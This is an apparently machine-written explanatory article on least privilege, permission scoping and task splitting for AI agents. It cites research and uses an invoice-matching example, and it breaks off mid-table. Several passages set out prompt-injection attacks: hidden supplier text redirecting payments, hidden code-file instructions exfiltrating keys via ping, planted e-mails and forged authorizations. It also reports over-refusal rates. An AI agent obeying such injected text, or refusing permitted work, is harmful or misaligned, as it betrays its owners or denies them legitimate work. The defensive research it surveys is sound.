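# Least privilege and task segmentation for autonomous AI agents, and their limits in large deployments

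## What is least privilege, and what changes when the program is an AI agent?

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should hold only the permissions needed for the current task. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a ledger. Engineers developed the rule for shared computers, where one user's program could damage or expose another user's files. It now matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent may misread its task, or an attacker may steer it, and in either case its permissions limit what it can do to its owner's systems.

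### The principles of 1975

The usual statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles for building protection into shared computers. Under this one, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a program with few privileges does less damage when it fails or when somebody makes a mistake. The rule also reduces interaction among privileged programs, which leaves fewer openings for improper use, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused.

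Limits on what a program may do have to be enforced. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, therefore requires the system to check "every access to every object" for authority. To do this, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since.

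Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to deny access unless it has been explicitly granted, a principle they named fail-safe defaults. The argument is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant access, the system refuses a legitimate request and someone soon complains. If a system instead allows access by default and the administrator forgets a prohibition, it allows a request it should have refused, and ordinary use may never reveal the mistake.

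They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and thought changing permissions while programs run was a severe complication. Suppose an owner withdraws a user's access to a file the user has open. Letting the user finish may expose the file, but cutting the user off at once may ruin the work. An agent whose task changes several times a day often runs into this problem.

### An agent that matches invoices

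Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department must match October's supplier invoices to the ledger and draft e-mails about any mismatches. This example involves five resources: the invoice folder, the ledger, the supplier directory, the mailbox and the payment system. Software can have read or write access to each, which makes ten permissions. Writing to the mailbox means saving a draft for a person to send, and writing to the payment system means making a payment.

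| Resource | What a clerk's role holds | What the October task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | read | read |
| Ledger | read, write | read |
| Supplier directory | read | read |
| Mailbox | read, write | write (drafts) |
| Payment system | read, write (make payments) | nothing |

A human clerk holds eight of the ten permissions. The company reserves the other two, altering filed invoices and changing the supplier directory, for other staff. This prevents a clerk from both changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. The October task needs four permissions.

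An agent's scope is the full set of permissions it holds for a task, together with any limits on arguments, time or number of uses. An over-grant is a permission the task does not need. An agent working under the clerk's role has four: changing the ledger, reading the mailbox, viewing payments and making them. An under-grant is the lack of a permission the task needs, such as the right to save drafts, without which the agent cannot finish.

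### Why the clerk holds eight

Companies usually hand out permissions by role. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, set out the idea formally at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An administrator attaches transactions to a role, such as teller or pharmacist, and then attaches people to the role. A transaction is a procedure together with the data it touches. Write $AR(s)$ for the role that person $s$ is currently using and $TA(r)$ for the transactions that role $r$ carries. The central rule is then

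$$exec(s,t) \Rightarrow t \in TA(AR(s))$$

In words, $s$ can execute transaction $t$ only if the active role includes $t$. The "only if" allows further restrictions, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn mention a trainee who holds the supervisor's role with some transactions blocked. The formalism therefore allows a company to restrict a role to a single task.

Tying each role to specific procedures on specific data also makes it possible to separate jobs that read and write permissions alone can't distinguish. A bank teller who records deposits and a supervisor who corrects them both need to read and write the same files, but they use different procedures. Roles can also divide duties so that no one person both initiates and authorizes a payment.

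Roles make access easier to administer because employees join and leave them often, while the roles themselves change slowly. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this made least privilege easy to enforce for ordinary users. A later NIST bulletin, *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, describes the problem roles were meant to solve. In systems with looser controls, people in a job category may have more access than they need because it is difficult to tailor access to each person.

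In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) regards roles as a compromise that companies settled for because nobody could scope a human employee's access task by task. Many companies now give agents a fixed set of credentials covering everything the role might require, so every credential is exposed even when the current task doesn't use it. Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "job". Ferraiolo and Kuhn meant a post in an organization, and a clerk's post requires the right to pay suppliers, even though the task of doing October's matching does not. Noyan's case is stronger for agents than for people, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read before the work starts.

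### The confused deputy

Excess permissions matter more because programs don't always use them only for their owners' purposes. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the standard account of this failure, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler gathered statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to STAT, a file in the same directory, so the staff gave it a license to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file named BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, the operating system found that the compiler held the license, and the debugging output overwrote the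 billing records.

Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people were allowed to send output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters". Its authority to write statistics came from Tymshare and its authority to write debugging output came from the user, but it could not specify which authority to use for a given request. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two.

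Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define a deputy as a program that manages authority from several sources. It becomes a confused deputy when someone manipulates it into using that authority inappropriately. They trace the weakness to ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone with the right standing. A Unix program, for example, asks to open a file by naming it, without presenting a credential.

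Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an "unforgeable ticket." A capability is one object that both designates a resource and carries the right to use it. Tymshare's staff would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would supply one for the debugging file, so the compiler would not need file names. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to pass on, so the compiler would not need a list of forbidden names either.

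Capabilities also allow finer-grained permissions. Miller and colleagues note that systems that attach a list of permitted users to each file mostly recognize user accounts, because administrators have to keep the lists current. Capability systems can give each running program its own set of capabilities. Scoping by task depends on this, because the system has to treat two runs of the same agent, one matching invoices and one paying them, as separate holders of capabilities.

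### What an agent is

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that act for human users "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A host program gives the model the task and a description of each available tool. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example to read a particular invoice. The host runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next call, and the loop continues until the task is complete.

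The model by itself only produces text. Other software carries out the calls that change a ledger or a bank account, so complete mediation has to happen there. An enforcement point is software outside the model that checks every tool call and allows or refuses it.

Larger tasks may involve several agents, with an orchestrator that divides the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. In the accounts department, one sub-agent might read invoices while another drafts e-mails. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) place these agents in a line of authority that runs from a human user, through the organization that deploys the system, to the tools. They warn that authority can drift along this line, so a tool may receive a request with valid credentials but no record of what the user asked for. The number of tools is also growing,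 and they cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

### Why an agent that reads strangers' text is a confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

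The title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Parameterized queries prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, whatever the input contains. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will fully prevent prompt injection, and would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should assume that, in the worst case, an attacker gains control of the agent's tools.

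In the accounts department, the attacker might be a supplier who hides white text on a white page, saying that the account number has changed and the invoice must be settled today. The agent reads this text while holding the company's authority, and like Hardy's compiler, it has no reliable way to stop someone else's input from directing how it uses that authority. If it has the clerk's role, it can make the payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes such cases this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." With only the task's four permissions, the agent could not move money, though the same text could still spoil the matching or put something false or confidential into a draft.

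Sometimes the deputy's own user misuses it. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, answers. Running the agent with the employee's own permissions would prevent this, but it would not help with the invoice, because the clerk is allowed to pay suppliers.

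Models vary widely in how often they follow injected text. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a step the user's task required. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini did every time. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches, and the group averages have no confidence intervals. Still, a better model clearly helps, but the flagship average of nearly one in five is far too high for the model to be the only safeguard on a payment system.

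In the same work, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent sees, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock payment service, LangChain's default path ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The account name was well-formed, and nothing compared it with the merchant's real one. An enforcement point with a list of verified accounts refused the same call. The finding applies only to defaults, since developers can add such a check themselves. The list has to come from people, because if the model could write it, the injection that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list.

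David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applied literally to the October task, the rule leaves the agent with almost no privileges while it reads an invoice, because the supplier has no right to see the ledger. The rule could work only if one agent read the invoices and another did the matching.

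### What ordinary software supplied

Least privilege was never easy to apply, but several features of ordinary software helped. Christodorescu and colleagues use Android phones as the comparison. The operating system's makers define a set of permissions. An app's developer, who knows what the app is for, chooses from that set, and the user sees the choice at installation. The app does a fixed set of things, and an analyst can inspect its code to see whether it needs the permissions requested.

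An agent receives its task in natural language. One example in the paper is a request to report that a job is done by commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right scope lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. A colleague would understand this immediately, yet the request doesn't specify any permissions. Similarly, the request "match October's invoices" doesn't refer to the supplier directory, where the agent will find the addresses for its e-mails.

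An agent's program also can't be inspected in advance, because the agent composes it as it runs, choosing each call after seeing the result of the last. A conventional service account, as Surapani and colleagues point out, runs stable code against resources that someone chose beforehand. Some of what an agent reads should change what it does next. It may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and reasonably read both, and it has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. A blanket ban on taking direction from its input would therefore block useful work as well as attacks.

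And the agent's policy is a general list that the product's makers drew up for everyone, not one written for this particular task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how this went wrong in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The product asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let `ping`, a network test, run freely. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the address that `ping` looked up, and the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. The task may not have needed `ping`, let alone `ping` with arbitrary arguments. In the paper's table of eleven real attacks on agents, six violated least privilege. All eleven involved information flowing where it should not, so tighter scopes would have solved only part of the problem.

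Even a correct scope goes out of date when the user asks for something new. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that a system could clear the agent's context and work out a new scope, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Otherwise, the system must extend the scope while untrusted text is still in the context. Suppose the clerk reads the October results and replies, "Good, now pay the ones that match." The agent now needs permission to make payments, which is what an attacker would most want it to have, and its context still contains text that suppliers wrote.

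## How can a system work out which permissions a task needs?

Before an enforcement point can check an agent's actions, the system has to translate a request such as "match October's invoices" into permissions. The main methods base these permissions on the employee's role, the text of the request, or the agent's next proposed call, and they differ in how narrowly they can limit access.

### Four levels of scope

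Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a system can set scope. Four apply to a single agent, and the October task illustrates each.

| Level | What the system decides | In the October task |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | which tools appear in the agent's list | invoice folder, ledger, supplier directory and drafts, but no payment tool |
| Current step | whether the next step needs a given tool | the draft tool appears once the matching has found a mismatch |
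| Arguments | which values a call may contain | ledger entries for October only; drafts only to addresses in the directory |
| Data returned | how much the tool hands back | the directory returns an e-mail address without the bank details |

The four permissions that the October task needs limit the agent only at the top level. An agent with those permissions could still read ten years of ledger entries and copy them into a draft addressed to a competitor.

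Most web services stop at the top level too. They rely on OAuth, the standard way for a user to let one program act on their account with another. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so it never learns what amount or recipient the user intended. A $500 cap wouldn't help much, since the agent could still send $499. There are also too many combinations of amount and recipient to list in advance, and some values don't exist until the task is under way, as when a user asks to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance".

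### Narrowing a role with a classifier

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) starts with a table that sets a fixed ceiling on the permissions an agent in each department may ever hold. The Legal ceiling, for example, excludes database access because no Legal work at the company involves querying a database. Since the ceiling is the same for every task in a department, a classifier then predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. An Engineering agent asked to summarize a knowledge-base page gets permission to read the knowledge base but loses access to the other twelve tools in its ceiling.

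The classifier is separate from the agent, which never declares what permissions it needs. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score, and the system requires a higher score for dangerous permissions than for harmless ones. A few fixed rules then prevent the agent from holding dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and sending e-mail outside the company. The agent receives a permission only if the ceiling includes it, the classifier predicts it and no rule removes it.

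To test the design, Noyan invented a software company called TechCorp, with six departments, and had a language model write 600 task requests from the company's policy document. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions needed to complete it, choosing from a list of fifteen. The list covers code repositories, tickets, chat, e-mail, customer records, databases, web requests and files, and separates reading from writing where the difference matters for security. An expert review of 60 requests agreed closely with the labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.917 at first and 0.967 after a second look at the disagreements.

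Noyan then trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, and training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor.

The main measure is severity-weighted exposure. Each permission $p$ carries a weight $w_p$ of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have weight 3, eight have weight 2 and three have weight 1, so an agent holding all fifteen has an exposure of 31. If $R$ is the set of permissions that a method withholds for a task, the share of exposure it removes is

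$$E = \frac{1}{31}\sum_{p \in R} w_p$$

Averaged over the 100 test tasks, the results were as follows.

| Method | Weight removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| Ceiling, classifier and combination rules | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Noyan treats the threefold gap between 27.9% and 84.4% as what companies lose by scoping agents by role. Both figures use an agent with all fifteen permissions as the baseline, which slightly overstates the benefit of every method because no department's ceiling at TechCorp has a weight above 26. For a company that already scopes agents by role, the more relevant figure is the 78.3% of the remaining weight that the classifier removes.

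The measure also counts a wrongful refusal as a gain, so a system that withheld everything would score 100%. The 0.2 points that the ceiling adds to the classifier came from two tasks where it removed something the task needed. Even a perfect classifier, which would remove only surplus permissions, could score no more than about 86%. At the setting in the table, the classifier left an average weight of 4.89 in place, of which only 0.53 was surplus, so the main problem is now wrongful refusals rather than excess permissions.

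### Over-grants, under-grants and the 10% limit

Noyan measures an over-grant rate, the share of tasks that received at least one permission they didn't need, and an under-grant rate, the share that lacked at least one they did need. At a middle setting, RoBERTa-large over-granted on 23% of tasks and under-granted on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model given instructions and six examples, over-granted on 42% and under-granted on 11%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies over-granted on 33% and under-granted on 43%, so the job needs a language model of some kind.

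Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for letting such a system block calls in a real company. Under-grants had to affect fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision had to reach 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that a task needed, averaged over the fifteen tasks. The next table shows results for six settings. Where a setting has three numbers, they are the confidence required for high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk permissions. "Surplus" is the average weight of unneeded permissions per task.

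| Confidence required | RoBERTa under-grants | RoBERTa surplus | RoBERTa precision | Haiku under-grants | Haiku surplus | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.42 | 0.941 | 22% | 0.67 | 0.895 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 0.915 | 14% | 0.91 | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.63 | 0.897 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.65 | 0.898 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.848 |
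| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 18% | 0.72 | 0.885 | 11% | 1.26 | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.832 | 10% | 2.88 | 0.697 |

No setting meets the standard. Noyan recommends 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 with RoBERTa-large, which passes on precision but under-grants on 21% of tasks, or 23% once the role ceiling applies. With only 100 test tasks, a measured 21% is consistent with a true rate of about 14% to 30%, all above the limit. Loosening the thresholds doesn't solve the problem, because precision falls below 0.90 while under-grants are still at 18%.

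One reason is that a task counts as under-granted if it lacks any single permission, so small error rates on several permissions add up. The misses were also spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so there was no obvious one to fix. Noyan tried using a fixed list of approved cases to decide on external e-mail. That raised precision to 0.940 and cut under-grants to 18%, which was still 8 points too high.

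Noyan concludes that the permissions are too coarse and that a better classifier would help little. The evidence for this is fairly good for over-grants, a quarter of which involve permission to read databases, which covers both harmless and sensitive tables. But splitting that permission in two wouldn't obviously reduce under-grants, and under-grants are the reason the system doesn't meet the standard.

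A task granted too few permissions either fails or interrupts somebody to ask for more, so Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to count false denials and the burden on users alongside blocked attacks. A company could avoid the interruptions by running Noyan's system in an observe-only mode, which grants every permission up to the ceiling and logs each call that the full system would have refused. The log may help investigators, but the mode doesn't stop any of those calls.

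### Rules against combinations

The three combination rules come from TechCorp's policy:

- An agent that can read databases loses web access, except in Data and Analytics.
- An agent that can read databases loses external e-mail, except in four departments whose work requires both.
- An agent that can read uploaded files loses web access in every department.

They target what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which one agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out.

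The rules never fired when applied after RoBERTa-large, so the last two rows of the exposure table are identical. When Noyan removed the exemptions and applied the two database rules to every department, the rules fired on seven test tasks, removed a correctly granted permission in six of them, and raised the under-grant rate from 23% to 28%.

Noyan argues for testing a backstop with the other layers switched off. Without the classifier, the rules cut the weighted ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both halves of the forbidden pair and were blocked only because the department's ceiling included both. A system that blocked the agent only when it tried to use the second half should avoid nearly all of these refusals, but Noyan has not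 yet tested one.

All these results come from one invented company, TechCorp. When generated tasks needed permissions outside a department's ceiling, Noyan revised the policy, and such conflicts fell from 46 to 3. This was a sensible way to find gaps in the policy, but it probably made roles fit the work more neatly at TechCorp than they do at a real company. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may have partly memorized what each department usually needs. Finally, each permission in the study grants a whole tool without limiting its arguments, and none covers making a payment, so we can't tell from the study how well a classifier would handle the invoice agent's most dangerous permission.

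### Writing limits on arguments

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. Conseca gives the model the request, the tool documentation and whatever context the developer trusts. For each type of tool call, the policy states whether the agent may make it, what pattern the arguments must match, and a human-readable reason. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy, so text that misleads the agent has no effect on the check.

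In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work e-mails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The agent can't delete anything.

In tests of the Conseca prototype on 20 file and e-mail tasks, each run five times with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade every change, since every task involved writing something. Some tasks failed under Conseca because it denied steps they didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before filling it, and the simple agent then got stuck.

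The security test used a single planted e-mail that asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent e-mails. This shows that the approach can work, but one attack is too few to give a success rate.

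Developers have to choose which context Conseca trusts. More context makes the policy more accurate but gives an attacker more places to insert malicious text. The prototype trusts file names, which would be a mistake in an accounts department, where suppliers may name the invoice files they send. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes the model writing the policy is safe. A hijacked agent could also anticipate the policy and propose a series of actions that are each allowed but cause harm together.

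PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, derives the expected calls themselves. The user signs the text of the task, and every server involved receives a copy. Say the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program. Ordinary code extracts from it the one call that Chase should expect, along with its conditions. Writing $b$ for the balance, that call is

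$$\text{transfer}(\text{Me}, \text{Citi}, b/4) \quad \text{provided } b > 1000$$

Chase doesn't have $b$ yet. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns a figure, say $1,200, in a signed "envelope" that records which call produced the figure. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with its payment request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks the condition and calculates that the payment should be $300. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase stops and asks the user.

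Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks for studying prompt injection. They added 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition, and PAuth stopped all of them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 left out details or referred to another source for them, like the request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". After these tasks were reworded to fill the gaps, all 100 ran. The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model.

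These are the strongest results of any method here, and they extend down to the level of arguments. But they depend on favourable tasks, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and on the servers' models translating correctly. Every server also sees the full text of the task, which some users won't want.

The October task would fit PAuth badly. The restricted Python has no loops, so the model would have to write out the steps for each invoice before knowing how many there are. Where a value depends on a language model's reading of a file, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no actual value can match. This would happen with much of what the agent takes from an invoice, so the clerk would have to answer many questions.

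### Deciding at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts which tools an agent can use as the task proceeds. Before deployment, it inventories the agent's tools and labels each one by risk. By default, read-only tools are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk. At each step the agent proposes its next calls. If they are all low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If they are all high-risk, the agent keeps only the tools it proposed, and a separate model judges each call against a short summary of the task's progress. If the proposal mixes the two, the low-risk calls go ahead and the high-risk calls wait for a later step.

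Betser and colleagues ran AgenTRIM with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on 629 versions containing injected instructions. Attacks succeeded in 24.3% of cases without AgenTRIM and 2.3% with it. The share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 71.1% to 77.1%, which is unusual for a security measure. The progress summary seems to be responsible for the increase, since agents often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly and the completion rate fell when the researchers removed the summary. AgenTRIM took about 1.85 times as long as the plain agent and cost twice as much.

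Most of the remaining attacks came from one injection, which told the agent to visit a web page. It worked in about half of the 21 chat tasks that contained it. Opening a page counts as reading, so no judge reviewed the call. Under the default labels, the invoice agent would keep all its reading tools, including the mailbox and payment records if the company had connected them. A company can relabel sensitive reading tools as high-risk, but labelling every tool high-risk substantially reduced the number of tasks completed.

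AgenTRIM also infers which tools a task needs from what the agent proposes. If a hijacked agent proposes a payment, AgenTRIM adds the payment tool to the agent's list, and only the judge can then block the payment. The judge never receives the agent's reasoning, but its summary draws on tool outputs, so an attacker's text could still reach it indirectly.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use fixed rules where AgenTRIM uses a judge. In their method, causal gating, each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk, and any authorization it requires. Software searches for a path from what the system has established so far to the goal, preferring paths with fewer risky tools, and finds the tools that could serve as the next step. If $F_t$ is that set at step $t$, $s_t$ the facts established so far and $\alpha_i$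 the authorizations that tool $i$ requires, the agent sees only

$$V_t = \{\, i \in F_t : i \text{ is low-risk, or } \alpha_i \subseteq s_t \,\}$$

If the goal is to answer a colleague's e-mail, the system hides the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the goal is only to summarize the e-mail, it hides the tool throughout. When no trusted step can supply a missing authorization, the system withholds the risky tool and asks for human help.

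Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote 182 tasks, 80 of which offered the agent a tempting but risky tool, and built 240 attack trials from those 80. Their simulated agent obeyed every injection it could. It made the injected call in all trials when it could see every tool, in 25% when it saw only the tools on a path to the goal, and in none when the authorization gate was also added. With seven commercial and open models, the rate likewise fell from 25% to zero, and the gate did not reduce the number of completed tasks at the recommended setting.

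The zero follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool the system doesn't offer. The 25% comes from the benchmark, where 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. More importantly, every task came with its goal already written out as facts, so the test skipped the translation from ordinary language, which Noyan's classifier gets wrong on a fifth of tasks. The gate also doesn't limit a tool's arguments, so an injection could still redirect a message once the sending tool is available.

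This protection also depends on where the authorizations come from. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let injected text forge them, the attack rate went back up to 25%.

### When someone manipulates the request

Noyan acknowledges that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". All 600 tasks in the study were legitimate, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. The ceiling limits the damage, because a manipulated classifier can at worst grant everything in it except the combinations that the rules forbid. Before those rules apply, the average exposed weight is 22.35, more than four times the 4.85 exposed when the classifier works. The rules remove nothing for TechCorp's Finance department, so a successful manipulation would leave it as exposed as it was with roles alone.

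The classifier can read the request before any outside data arrives. When the clerk types "match October's invoices", the system fixes the scope before the agent opens a file. Hidden text from a supplier may still mislead the agent, but it comes too late to widen the scope. Conseca and PAuth both work this way. Conseca's policy model receives only trusted context, and PAuth's servers translate signed text with a model that has no access to outside data. This protection seems to work when the request is complete and the clerk alone wrote it.

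This approach fails if the request already contains outside text. A clerk might paste in a supplier's e-mail and add "please deal with this". A signature would then prove that the clerk submitted the text, but the supplier would have written most of it. The same problem arises when a sub-agent gets its task from an orchestrator that has already read invoices.

A request can also point to data that the system hasn't read yet. Tsai and Bagdasarian's example is "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". A policy written beforehand has to forbid nearly everything or allow nearly anything. PAuth asks the user in such cases, or the agent can look up the missing value first and submit a reworded task with that value highlighted for approval. But then the agent has read outside data before the request is final, and safety depends on the user noticing that a highlighted account number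 is wrong. (Needs that come to light only halfway through the work raise a similar problem.)

Sometimes even an honest and complete request doesn't show which permissions a task needs. To study this, Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, built 100 pairs of simulated company tasks. In almost every pair, the requests are identical and only a record inside the company differs. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent should pay if the company has verified the recipient, but if the verification failed, it should refuse without opening the recipient's bank details.

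The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of pairs. Of the violations, 78.3% involved reading a protected record too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had gathered enough evidence. Two configurations of Gemini 4 read protected records too early in about a third of the unauthorized cases. Two configurations of GPT-6.2 rarely did so, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

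Zhao and Lin tested agents that relied on their own judgment, without a permission classifier, but the pairs are a problem for any method that reads only the request. Such a method must give the same answer in both versions, so a plain yes or no to reading the bank details will be wrong in one of them.

A conditional answer could be right in both cases, for example by allowing the agent to open the bank details only after the verification record shows a pass. PAuth's conditions and the authorizations in causal gating can both express this. Zhao and Lin's other experiment suggests that such conditions would help. On 12 tasks with protected records, they told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results, and success on the pairs rose from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%. The system still has to identify the check, and in the invoice example the agent finds it only by looking up the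 company's payment policy.

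## How does splitting a task and isolating control limit what one agent can do?

Even with exactly the right scope, an agent doing the October task has access to the ledger, the supplier directory and the drafts folder while it reads suppliers' text. Task segmentation divides such a job among separate agents or steps, each with its own scope. This shrinks each agent's reach, the set of actions it could take if it were compromised or mistaken. Many designs also use control isolation, which keeps whatever decides the next action separate from the data being processed, so that the data can't influence the decision.

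### Privilege separation

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces these designs to privilege separation, a technique that Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described in 2003. It applies to programs that need special rights for a few operations but spend most of their time handling input from strangers. Such a program is split into two processes. A small parent process keeps the rights, and a larger child process handles that input with almost no rights. The child must ask the parent for each privileged operation through a narrow interface, so an attacker who takes over the child gains only what the interface offers. OpenSSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers, works this way.

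The interface therefore matters as much as the split. If the parent ran any command the child sent it, the separation would achieve nothing. Securing the interface is harder with agents than with ordinary processes, because agents usually communicate in free text, which can carry instructions.

### Splitting the October task

The October task's four permissions divide naturally between two agents.

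| Agent | Permissions | Also receives |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | read the invoice folder, read the ledger | nothing |
| Writer | read the supplier directory, write drafts | the matcher's report |

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice. The matcher reads it but can't look up an address or save a draft, so it can't directly send ledger entries out of the company. It can still report a false match or leave out an invoice. If it reports in ordinary prose, the hidden text could also make it include a competitor's ledger entries and a request to put them in the next e-mail. The writer, which is allowed to write drafts, would then read that request.

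The company can close most of this path by restricting the report to four numbers, which can't contain written instructions: the supplier number, the invoice number, the amount on the invoice and the amount in the ledger. The company should assign the invoice number itself on receipt, because a supplier could type an instruction in place of its own invoice number. Ordinary code can also reject any supplier number that isn't in the directory.

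A hostile invoice can still state a false amount or give another supplier's number, which would address the draft to the wrong company. The person who sends the drafts might notice the error. The split is also looser than the rule Willison and Bista discussed, which would require a third agent to read the invoices without access to the ledger.

### What may pass between the parts

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a similar split on an e-mail assistant. A reader agent opened the e-mails and stored a summary. An actor agent, which could send e-mail, saw only the summary. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different attacks from a public contest, kept the 649 that had made a single agent running GPT-5 mini send an unauthorized message, and ran those against three designs.

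| Design | Successful attacks | Share of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that must write a structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
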